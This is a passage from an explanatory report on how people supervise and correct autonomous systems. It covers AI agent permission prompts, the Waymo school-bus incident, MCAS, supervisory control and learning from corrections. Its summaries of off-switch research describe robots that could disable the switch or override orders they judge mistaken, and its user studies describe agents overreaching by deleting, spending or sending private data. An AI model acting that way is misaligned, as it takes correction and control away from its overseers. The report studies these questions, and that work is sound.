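| Details, restriction and full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 44 |
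| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point decline. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

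The consequence statement worked no better than the log when the harm depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files before reaching the one in question.

The better prompts also take more attention. Answering 100 short prompts takes about 27 minutes at 16 seconds each, compared with 55 minutes for 100 consequence prompts at 33 seconds each, and people who have to read that many may start skimming them. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which probably kept people more suspicious than they would be in normal work. Detailed prompts therefore make most sense for the few actions that could cause serious damage, with software handling the rest.

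The monitor behind the prompt can do some of that work. In separate tests without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly less legitimate work.

### When a higher level helps

Deciding at a higher level can save effort without losing protection if the supervisor commits to an answer, decides about a category that matches the harm they want to prevent, and can see the consequences of the decision.

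Commitment helps explain why plays worked well in RoboFlag while standing rules did badly in Yan's study. Robots start carrying out a play once a person calls it, but an "ask" rule leaves the agent waiting for the same person to decide again later, when they may be busy or tired.

Yan's figures also suggest that people could block more overreach by committing to refusals in advance. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Ten people chose "never", but 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. If those 23 had chosen "never", the share of overreach blocked under standing rules would have risen from 39.6% to 52.7%. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, because they had not seen the day's actions.

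The other three categories, spending, sending and deleting, had only six "never" rules, which together blocked 11 overreach actions but also 11 necessary ones. For example, a ban on spending would block both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport. A narrower rule, such as "spend only on transport, up to $60", would block the pass and allow the ride. Yan suggests basing rules on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. More detailed rules take longer to write, though, and nobody has tested whether people would write them well.

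For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Their decisions about what to let an agent do depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent and where it was running. They were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access, but more reluctant about sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. The same command could therefore be acceptable in a test folder but not on a live system. These are self-reports, and people may be less careful after dozens of prompts in a day than they are in an interview.

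Salerno and colleagues also want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Suppose an agent asks to delete a database in order to rebuild it. A user who clicks "deny" may mean "make a backup first" or "stop trying to rebuild the database". If the agent wrongly assumes the user only wants a backup, it may keep making similar requests that the user has to refuse one at a time.

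Even a well-chosen rule depends on software that can recognise the actions it covers. Yan built a system that uses an AI model to sort an agent's tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a simulated test of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This didn't catch errors the system made with high confidence. In the experiment with 113 people, Yan instead assigned each action to its category by hand, so standing rules could give less protection in everyday use than they did in the study.

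Software could help people commit by proposing rules. Yan suggests that if someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the system could offer a rule that allows those messages and requires approval for messages to anyone else. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a real preference. Someone who has clicked "approve" 40 times without reading would get a proposal based on those clicks, and might approve that without reading it too.

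Showing users what a rule would do before it takes effect would reduce this risk. Yan proposes showing examples of the actions an "ask" rule would send back to the user, with an estimate of how often this would happen. The same preview could show what an "allow" rule would let through. For example, a developer about to allow all Python programs might see that the rule would have let the agent delete a folder the day before. The developer could then allow Python programs but exclude deletions. This takes one careful decision, made when no request is waiting for an answer.

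## Who should prevail when human and machine disagree?

A person can overturn a machine's correct decision to wait, as happened in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms, which Texas law requires drivers to stop for. The robotaxi stopped and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Someone in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

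This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them after the robotaxi stopped and before the person in Michigan answered. Seeing them pass may have led that person to think the signals were off, but the agency has not explained the mistake.

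The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agency is also investigating a Waymo car that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the road safety regulator is reviewing whether Waymo's software fix for school buses worked.

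### The promise to reject unsafe advice

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven driverless-vehicle companies gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. It argued that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances. The office also asked whether the person in Michigan had a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had shown them an old picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. The office itself says that the Waymo staff without US licences work overseas. Four vehicles went past while the robotaxi stood there, so the picture would probably have had to be seconds old, and Waymo's typical delay is a fraction of a second.

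Some companies promised more than others in their letters. Aurora wrote that its lorries act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, and Nuro wrote that its system overrides any input that could create a safety risk. Tesla described its limits on remote driving but did not explicitly promise that its cars would reject bad advice.

In a passage on cybersecurity in its letter, Waymo claims broadly that the car can refuse any guidance it considers unsafe. It also makes the narrower claim that it designs the car to refuse unsafe paths and tests this in every software release. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, for example by looking for a cyclist in the way. In Austin, however, the answer "No" concerned the very fact the car had asked about. The lane past the bus may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.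 Waymo's claim about paths could therefore be true without offering any protection against a false answer.

Outsiders can't tell how often the cars reject bad advice, because Waymo declined to give the senator details of incidents in which remote assistance played a part. It said the information was commercially confidential.

### What a "No" is worth

Waymo describes its staff's answers as advice that the car can use or reject. To do that sensibly, the car has to combine the answer with what it already believes. Suppose it is 90% sure that the signals are active, and the person gets such questions wrong 5% of the time, whichever answer is correct. (Both figures are invented.) In 1,000 stops like this, the signals are active 900 times, and the person wrongly answers "No" in 45 of those. The signals are off 100 times, and the person correctly answers "No" in 95. The chance that the signals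 are active after a "No" is therefore

P(active | "No") = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 45 / 140 ≈ 32%.

The car should now treat the signals as probably off. Whether it should move depends on how harmful each error would be. Suppose an unnecessary wait is a loss of 10 units and asking a second person is a loss of 1. Suppose also that the second person is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently. The table gives the expected loss from each choice after the first "No", for three questions with the same probabilities but different stakes.

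| Cost of going ahead wrongly | Go | Wait | Ask a second person | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (taking a slower lane) | 0.6 | 6.8 | 1.4 | Go |
| 100 (scraping a barrier) | 32 | 6.8 | 2.9 | Ask again |
| 10,000 (passing a bus that is loading children) | 3,214 | 6.8 | 7.8 | Wait |

A second "No" would still leave a 2.4% chance that the school bus's signals were active, which is too high to justify passing, so asking again would waste time. At these costs, the car should pass the bus after one "No" only if it had put the chance of active signals below about 2% before asking. Waiting also has an advantage that the table leaves out, because the stop arms eventually fold and the bus drives off.

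The Austin car may have been far less than 90% sure, or its software may have given the answer too much weight or ignored that one mistake could do more harm than the other. We can't tell which from its request for help, because Waymo says its cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed.

### The case for obedience

A machine that can reject what people tell it might also reject a correct order to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a machine that is trying to help someone would let that person switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot considers an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or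 presses the off switch.

Suppose a delivery robot could leave a parcel with a neighbour. There is an 80% chance that the customer would like this, which is worth 10, and a 20% chance that they would hate it, which is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot asks first and the customer always decides correctly, only the good deliveries go ahead, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

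The result changes if the customer sometimes gives the wrong answer. If this happens with probability *e*, asking is worth 8 − 12*e*, and the robot does better by acting alone once *e* exceeds one third. A robot that is 99% sure the customer would be happy should ask only if the customer is wrong less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to accept any correction from a person who might be wrong.

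For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the team derived the incentive to wait as

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, so π′ measures how sharply approval rises as actions get better. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

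Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler can't judge its driving. But a designer can't secure obedience just by making a robot very uncertain about what to do, because past a certain point more uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

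The model covers a single decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot could learn about *U* in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide. The model also assumes that the human knows *U* exactly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and gives each side information that the other lacks. Under the best joint strategy, the robot then sometimes avoids being switched off, even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less.

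### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the question to a long series of orders. The human knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the human's preferences from all the orders so far. The second robot takes the action that best fits its estimate, even if this differs from the latest order.

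If a person ever makes mistakes, the best possible robot that learns their preferences from their orders will, on average, outperform one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. Its advantage is eventually largest with people who make many mistakes, although it learns their preferences more slowly because their orders are a poor guide to what they want.

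This result depends on the robot being able to represent everything the human cares about. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes speed and battery use but not noise. At night, its supervisor keeps sending it the long way round to avoid waking people. No combination of speed and battery use explains these orders, so the robot treats them as mistakes and takes the short route. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed the obedient robot.

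Milli and colleagues also designed a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders even if it disagrees with them, and checks whether its method of estimating preferences would have led it to follow each one had it been the first order. With a suitable model, the answer should almost always be yes. If it often isn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the safeguard improved robots whose models had missing features and did not make the others worse. The team concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

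Both models are simpler than real supervision because they assume that the robot shares the human's goals and that the human's errors follow a simple formula. They also deal with what the human *wants*, which the human is naturally better placed to know. In Austin, the question was whether some lights were flashing, and a person looking at video may have had worse evidence than the car. A supervisor's judgment should therefore count for more on where a parcel should go than on what is in front of the vehicle.

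### When the machine wins and is wrong

A machine can also act on false information and overpower people who are right. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, that sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. According to the 2019 final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, MCAS relied on this one sensor and kept pushing the nose down. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

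On older 737s, pilots could stop the automatic trim, which adjusts the tail to raise or lower the nose, by pulling back on the control column. Boeing designed MCAS to keep working when they did this. Two switches would have cut power to the trim motor, and the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used them to deal with the same fault. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and had assumed that pilots would counter a false activation within about three seconds. The NTSB noted in its 2019 safety recommendations that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

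In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the switches, according to Ethiopia's accident investigators. The aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel, and they apparently switched the power back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. A right to override the machine doesn't help much if people don't know how to use it or lack the physical strength to do so.

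Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the nose rises too far, and never to push the nose down so hard that pilots can't counter it with the column. Any one of these changes would have made it easier for the Lion Air crew to override it.

The F-16's Auto GCAS, which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona, also takes control from a human, but only when a crash is imminent. It flies one short recovery and then hands the aircraft back. A conscious pilot can cancel the recovery, but it requires no action from the pilot, so it also protects one who is unconscious. Its developers put avoiding harm and not getting in the pilot's way ahead of preventing every crash. As a result, a disoriented pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft is climbing could cancel a recovery that would have saved them.

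### When the human doesn't notice the disagreement

*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes an experiment in which most participants, unlike the Lion Air crew, didn't realise that something was working against them. Thirteen people at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, supervised a ground robot searching for targets. When the robot found one, the participant took manual control to identify it on the video. At that moment the experimenters triggered a battery failure, which made the robot start driving back to base.

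The screen showed the change in three places. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the control mode blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared. According to the eye tracker, nine of the 13 people missed all three because they were focused on the video. They kept trying to steer towards the target while the robot attempted to return to base.

Tessier and Dehais call this kind of disagreement an authority conflict. In their scheme, an agent has "pre-emptability" over a resource, such as the steering, if it can take that resource from whoever is using it. If the human and the machine both have this power, they can take control from each other indefinitely. MCAS and the Lion Air pilots did much the same with the aircraft's trim.

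In a second experiment, with 11 people, the team replaced the video for four seconds with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base". Nine people handed control back at once. The other two disagreed with the decision to return. They said they had understood the message but thought there was enough battery left to finish, and they may have been right.

The groups were small and took part in separate experiments, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The remedy of blanking the video would also be dangerous for a remote driver unless the vehicle could stop or steer safely by itself, because a vehicle moving at 10 mph travels about 18 metres in four seconds. But the result suggests that adding another alarm may not help someone whose attention is fixed on one part of the screen.

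### Four possible rules

Designers could settle disagreements with any of four rules. Each would have worked differently in the cases above.

| Rule | Austin school bus | Lion Air flight | F-16 with an unconscious pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human always wins | Car passes the bus | Pilots keep the nose up | No help unless the machine may act when nobody gives an order |
| The machine may refuse, but only in the safer direction | Car waits | Fails if designers count "nose down" as safer | Machine pulls up |
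| A second person must confirm | Car waits for another answer | No help, since two pilots were already resisting | No time |
| Precedence depends on the possible harm | Car waits | Pilots win | Machine pulls up, but a conscious pilot can cancel |

The rule that the human prevails is the easiest to learn and leaves no doubt about who is responsible. It suits questions about goals, such as which parcel to deliver first. It works least well when the person has poor information or answers quickly. Waymo measures its remote staff on handling time as well as correctness, which may encourage quick answers.

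Letting the machine refuse in the safer direction would have been enough in Austin, where the car was already stationary and only had to stay there until the signals ended. But it is hard to decide in advance which direction is safer. MCAS pushed the nose down because that is the safe response when an aircraft is about to stall, although it is deadly near the ground with a faulty sensor. Staying put is usually safer for a car, but under this rule a car blocking an ambulance might refuse a correct order to move.

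A second person can catch some of the first person's mistakes. At the invented error rate of 5%, one person would wrongly wave a car past 50 of every 1,000 buses with active signals. If a second person also had to agree, and their mistakes were independent, the number would fall to 2 or 3. But the same glare in a video may mislead both people. If half of the first person's errors came from causes that always misled the second person too, the number would be about 26. A company could save staff time by asking for a second opinion only when an answer contradicts the car's own estimate and a mistake could hurt someone.

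Ranking by harm combines the other three rules. For a delivery vehicle, the supervisor could make the final decision on routes and deadlines. When stopped for a school bus, the vehicle would stay put until its sensors showed that the bus's signals were off, or until two people confirmed it. Nobody could remotely order it into a space where it detected a person. This rule gets every case in the table right, but partly because the outcomes are already known. A designer has to rank the harms beforehand, and the vehicle has to recognise which one it is facing.

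A ranking also gives supervisors more to remember. They need to know before an emergency which of their orders the machine can reject, and the screen should immediately show when the machine has rejected an order and why. Otherwise a supervisor may keep repeating an order that the vehicle will never carry out while an ambulance waits behind it.

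## Turning a correction into a limit while the system runs

Closing a blocked street to a whole fleet saves the supervisor from correcting each vehicle in turn, but the order has to take effect before the next vehicle arrives. Retraining the driving software takes too long for that.

A correction can take one of three forms. An exception applies to a single decision. A temporary limit covers every similar decision within some area or period. A lasting rule stays in force until someone changes it.

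In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann illustrates the difference between a one-time correction and a lasting one with an office coffee machine. Turning a knob adds water to one cup, and the next person gets the usual coffee. If the setting persisted, the next person would get weak coffee without knowing why. Herrmann would let users choose whether a change applies to this cup or to all later ones.

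If people keep making the same exception, it should probably become a rule. A driver who stops automatic parking once to protect a tree doesn't need to change the software, but one who parks beside that tree every day probably does. If lorry drivers suspend their automatic braking at every slip road, the system could propose suspending it at all slip roads and showing a clear warning in the cab. Herrmann wants a person to make the final decision, which seems wise because the log can't show whether the braking is badly tuned or the drivers are impatient.

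### Disabling an event

Since the 1980s, control engineers have studied how a program can hold a machine within a limit without operating it. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, treat a machine as something that produces a sequence of events, such as "part accepted" or "machine breaks down". A control program can disable some events, which they call controllable, but not the rest. They call this program a "supervisor", and a person sets the limit it enforces.

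The program can only enable or disable events. The machine still decides which enabled event happens, as Reniers and Cai point out in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024). A ban on one street therefore leaves the vehicle free to take any other.

Some limits are impossible to enforce this way. Let *L* be the set of all event sequences the machine can produce, *K* the set of sequences that the limit permits, and *K̄* the set of all beginnings of those sequences. With Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events, a limit is controllable if

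*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*.

Any permitted beginning must still be a permitted beginning after adding any uncontrollable event that could happen next. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) explains this as a guarantee that uncontrollable events can't push the machine outside the limit.

Suppose a delivery vehicle has four possible states, and its supervisor wants it never to block a narrow side street.

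| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| At the depot | Leave for the main road |
| On the main road | Turn into the side street, or return to the depot |
| In the side street | Turn out onto the main road, or break down |
| Blocking the side street | Nothing |

The only uncontrollable event is "break down". The sequence "leave, turn in" is a permitted beginning because the vehicle isn't blocking anything yet. But a breakdown can follow, which would violate the limit, so the limit isn't controllable. The program can't disable the breakdown, so it has to disable "turn in". The vehicle can then only leave the depot and return, and no uncontrollable event can make it violate the limit. The program has to disable the last event it can control before a violation, much as a backup controller has to brake while it can still stop in time.

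Disabling everything would also be safe, so Ramadge and Wonham look for the program that disables as little as possible. They proved that every limit contains a single largest controllable set of sequences, although that set may be empty. In one of their examples, a cat and a mouse share a maze of five rooms, and each animal has its own one-way doors. The program can close every door but one. It must prevent the animals from ever being in the same room and ensure that both can always return to where they started. The solution lets only one animal leave its starting room at a time. The animals could stand for driverless vehicles in a factory.

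Finding the least restrictive program gets harder as the number of machines grows. Ten machines with five states each have about 10 million combined states (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*). Engineers can write a separate program for each limit instead, but the programs may conflict.

A ban on turning in also doesn't help a vehicle already in the side street. Reniers and Cai extend the theory with events that the program can force to happen before an uncontrollable one. In the example, if the program could always force "turn out" before "break down", it could let the vehicle use the side street. A real breakdown could happen before the vehicle got out, so engineers should treat an event as forcible only if the machine can complete it in time.

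### Shields for learned policies

A shield applies the same idea to a learned control policy. At each step, it removes the unsafe actions from the policy's options, and the policy chooses from the rest. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) depends on the safety rule, a simplified model of the surroundings, and the policy's inputs and outputs, but not on how the policy works inside. A supervisor could therefore add a limit without retraining the policy. In most of the paper's experiments, the shield also improved learning.

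Shields can also take probability into account. The four-state example bans the side street no matter how rarely the vehicle breaks down. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In one test, a simulated agent crossed a grid containing lava, and the safety threshold, either 0.01 or 0.001, determined how far the shield kept the agent from the lava. If a delivery company accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a breakdown in the side street was 1 in 10,000, its vehicles could use the street.

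The main weakness is that someone has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that this is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the surroundings. A shield also only removes options, so a vehicle that can't turn into its preferred street takes its next choice, which may be a street that nobody has considered closing.

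### Working out what a push meant

So far, the supervisor has stated the limit, but often they only correct the machine, and the software has to infer what they want. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) studied a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table, so a person pushes it down. A conventional robot gives way and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Their robot uses the push as evidence that its goals are wrong and replans the rest of the movement.

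The robot scores each path by adding up features, such as length and height above the table, each multiplied by a weight. It first estimates the path the person wanted by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then compares the two paths. With *w* for the weights in a cost that the robot tries to minimise, Φ for a path's feature totals and α for the learning rate, the update is

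*w*(new) = *w*(old) − α × [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)].

Bajcsy and colleagues write the rule for a reward, which reverses the sign.

Suppose height has a weight of 0.2, the planned path has a height total of 8, and the push lowers that total to 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.2 − 0.1 × (5 − 8) = 0.5. The weight on length stays at 1. The robot can choose between a direct path (length 10, height 8) and a low path (length 12, height 3).

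| | Cost before the push | Cost after the push |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.6 | 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14.0 |
| Low path | 12 + 0.2 × 3 = 12.6 | 12 + 0.5 × 3 = 13.5 |

After one push, the robot takes the low path by itself. It would also stay low over a second table later in the same task, because it has changed a weight as well as its path.

Ten people tried the learning robot and the conventional one on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it low, and keeping it away from a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing the learning robot, and it followed the desired path more closely. They rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the conventional one. But they found it no more predictable. One said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode". A supervisor who can't tell what a correction has changed may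 not know whether another is needed.

The tasks were also unusually clear, because the researchers showed people the path they should aim for and only one weight was ever wrong. Bajcsy and colleagues left open when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task.

### One correction, several possible rules

A push often changes several features at once. Someone who pushes a cup towards the table may also tilt it by accident, and the robot may then learn to tilt cups. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compares a robot that updates every weight with one that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a simulation with clumsy pushes, the first robot needed corrections at an average of 5.2 time steps and the second at 3.6.

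The team then tested both robots with 12 people. When the height and the tilt both started out wrong, the robot that updated one weight at a time learned more accurately. When only the height was wrong, it disturbed the tilt less but learned the height less accurately. How long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between the robots. Choosing the largest change is a sensible guess at what the person meant to correct, but it fails if they meant the smaller one.

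Further corrections can narrow the possibilities. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that a robot misses information if it treats each correction separately. For example, a second push that straightens the cup suggests that the tilt from the first push was an accident.

Corrections to road vehicles have a wider range of possible explanations. A supervisor who sends one vehicle round a removal van may mean "avoid this street until the van leaves", "avoid narrow streets" or "this parcel can take the longer route". All three fit the correction equally well. The software could ask which one the supervisor meant, but answering would use up some of the attention the software is meant to save.

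Whether the software should ask about a correction depends on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause. In the blocked-street example, wrongly closing the street would add 33 minutes of driving, while wrongly leaving it open could take up to 3 minutes 40 seconds of the supervisor's time. A five-second question is worth asking in either case. After a push on a robot arm, a question would be a nuisance because the person can correct a wrong guess with another push. Without an answer, the software should usually treat a correction as an exception, because that limits how far a misunderstanding can spread.

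### Small additions to a frozen policy

In two projects from 2026, robots learn from corrections without changing their original control policy. In both, a small extra module adjusts the policy's actions, and a gate controls when the module can act. When the gate is closed, the robot behaves as it did before.

In *FlowCorrect*, Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a person nudge a robot arm with a virtual-reality controller when the arm was about to fail. The nudge shifted the robot's movement without replacing it, then faded after the person released the controller's button. For each situation in which the robot had failed, the team recorded ten corrected runs and added five successful ones so that the robot would keep its existing skills. Training took about 30 minutes, compared with 53 for retraining the whole policy on the same data.

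They tested the robot on four tasks, including pouring and inserting a part. For each task, they ran ten attempts in each of four hard situations and also tested 30 ordinary starting positions.

| Policy | Successes in 160 hard attempts | Success from ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 50% |
| Original plus small module | 134 | 65% |
| Fully retrained | 147 | 58% |

Full retraining fixed more of the hard cases, but the small module did better elsewhere. The gate seems to be the main reason, because success from ordinary positions fell to 54% without it.

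The module handled conflicting corrections poorly. In one hard situation, the robot succeeded in only three of ten attempts because a nearby position needed a correction in a different direction, and the module applied that correction to both positions. Corrections for a smaller cup also barely helped, with two successes in ten. Each update takes ten corrected runs and half an hour of training, so the method can help with the next day's work but is too slow to help with a vehicle arriving in ten minutes.

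In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026), a person made small adjustments during eight to ten runs of each task. The team trained the gate on the five time steps just before each correction began, so that it would open shortly before a person would have stepped in. They also used the corrections to work out which combinations of joint movements people used. The robot then practised alone, trying adjustments of that kind and learning which ones led to success.

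Over three tasks, successes rose from 12 to 27 out of 36 attempts. A version that directly copied the human corrections succeeded only 11 times, no better than the uncorrected robot. A correction that rescues one attempt may be a poor one to copy in the next, but this version could also adjust all seven joints freely, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from copying.

It also mattered which moments the gate was trained on. In ten runs without a person, a gate trained on the moments before corrections opened every time, while one trained on moments during corrections never opened, presumably because the person had already moved the arm when those moments were recorded. A log that starts when the supervisor touches the controls would therefore miss the most useful data, which comes from just before the correction.

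While the robot practised alone, the gate was open for 8.5% of time steps when it inserted a marker into a groove and 21.3% when it stacked cups. In the marker task, the gate recognised 17 of 36 corrections that the team had kept out of its training. Missing more than half is tolerable for a tool that improves success, because after a miss the robot does what it would have done anyway, but it would be unacceptable for a limit that protects people. The gate also reflects the habits of whoever made the corrections, and another person might step in earlier or later.

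For these reasons, a learned adjustment shouldn't be able to loosen a stated limit. Engineers can ensure this by having the shield check each action after the module has adjusted it.

### Limits that only tighten

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a stricter response to mistakes by military robots. In his untested design, an "ethical adaptor" would keep a running value, modelled on guilt, that rises when an attack does more unintended damage than the robot predicted. Once the value passed a threshold, the robot would lose the use of certain weapons for the rest of the mission. A review afterwards could add further restrictions.

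The design makes a limit easy to tighten and hard to loosen. That suits a machine whose next mistake could kill someone, even if it sometimes leaves the robot unable to finish its mission. But the adaptor can respond only to damage the robot detects, so a robot that missed the harm would continue as before, like the Cruise robotaxi that failed to detect a trapped pedestrian.

### Closing one street

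A street closure for a delivery fleet needs the opposite default, because an unnecessary closure wastes time every few minutes. Suppose a removal van blocks Mill Lane at 10:00 and could stay for up to two hours. The supervisor might issue this limit:

| Part of the limit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Area | Mill Lane, between Station Road and Park Street |
| Effect | No turning in at either end, but vehicles inside may drive out |
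| Duration | 10:00 to 10:40 |
| Author | The supervisor on duty, after seeing the first vehicle's video |
| Expiry | Ends at 10:40 unless the supervisor renews it |
| Conflict rule | The stricter limit applies to vehicles outside the area, and a person decides for any vehicle trapped inside |

The limit forbids turning in because that is the last decision the fleet's software controls. Once a vehicle is behind the van, the software can't make the van move.

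The expiry time also solves the problem of limits that depend on something the software can't detect. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates a result that a control program can enforce a limit exactly only if the limit is both controllable and observable. Observable means, roughly, that the program can detect enough to tell when the limit applies. "Closed while the van is there" isn't observable if no vehicle can detect the van, but "closed until 10:40" is, because the software has a clock.

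At 10:38, a passing vehicle could send the supervisor a picture of the lane. If the van is still there, the supervisor can renew the closure in about five seconds, and two renewals would cover the full two hours. If the van leaves at 10:35, the closure ends five minutes later without anyone having to remember to lift it. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the lane reopens, and at worst the next vehicle has to ask for help. A closure for a gas leak should instead stay in force until a named person lifts it.

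It matters who set the limit, because other vehicles will act on it without having seen the van. Vehicles in the same fleet can treat it as an order. Another company's vehicles might treat it as advice, since they can't check who issued it and a false closure could divert many vehicles at once. Everyone the limit affects should be able to see who set it and why, so that a supervisor on the next shift doesn't mistake it for a fault in the map.

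Suppose a second supervisor closes Park Street at 10:15 because of a school event. Each closure is reasonable alone, but together they trap any vehicle in Mill Lane between the van and Park Street. Ramadge and Wonham showed that two control programs can together block a machine even though each alone leaves it a way to finish its task. The software should therefore check that every vehicle has a way out before the second closure takes effect. If a vehicle doesn't, the software should keep it where it is and request the second supervisor's permission for it to leave along Park Street.

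If removal vans block Mill Lane on the last Friday of several months in a row, the software could propose closing it on those days. The supervisor who approves that rule should also set a date to review it, because the council may have widened the lane by then.

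## Do debriefs and retraining on interventions make the system better?

Closing a street prevents one mistake for an afternoon, but it doesn't change the vehicles' software, so the next removal van will cause the same trouble somewhere else. A company can try to make a correction last by holding a debrief and then changing its training, procedures or software. A debrief is a structured review of what people intended, what the machines planned, what happened and why. The company can also retrain the vehicle's control policy on the recorded interventions. Both methods require a good record of what happened.

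### What to record

An intervention record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct what the vehicle and the supervisor disagreed about. The entry for the first vehicle in Mill Lane might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | Sensor data from 60 seconds before the intervention to 60 seconds after |
| Proposed action | Wait behind the van |
| Executed action | Pass on the left at 5 mph |
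| Trigger | The vehicle asked for help after standing still for 20 seconds |
| Control | The supervisor chose the path and the vehicle steered |
| Supervisor | Person 14, in the third hour of a shift, with one other request waiting |
| Outcome | Passed without contact |
| Software | Release number and date |

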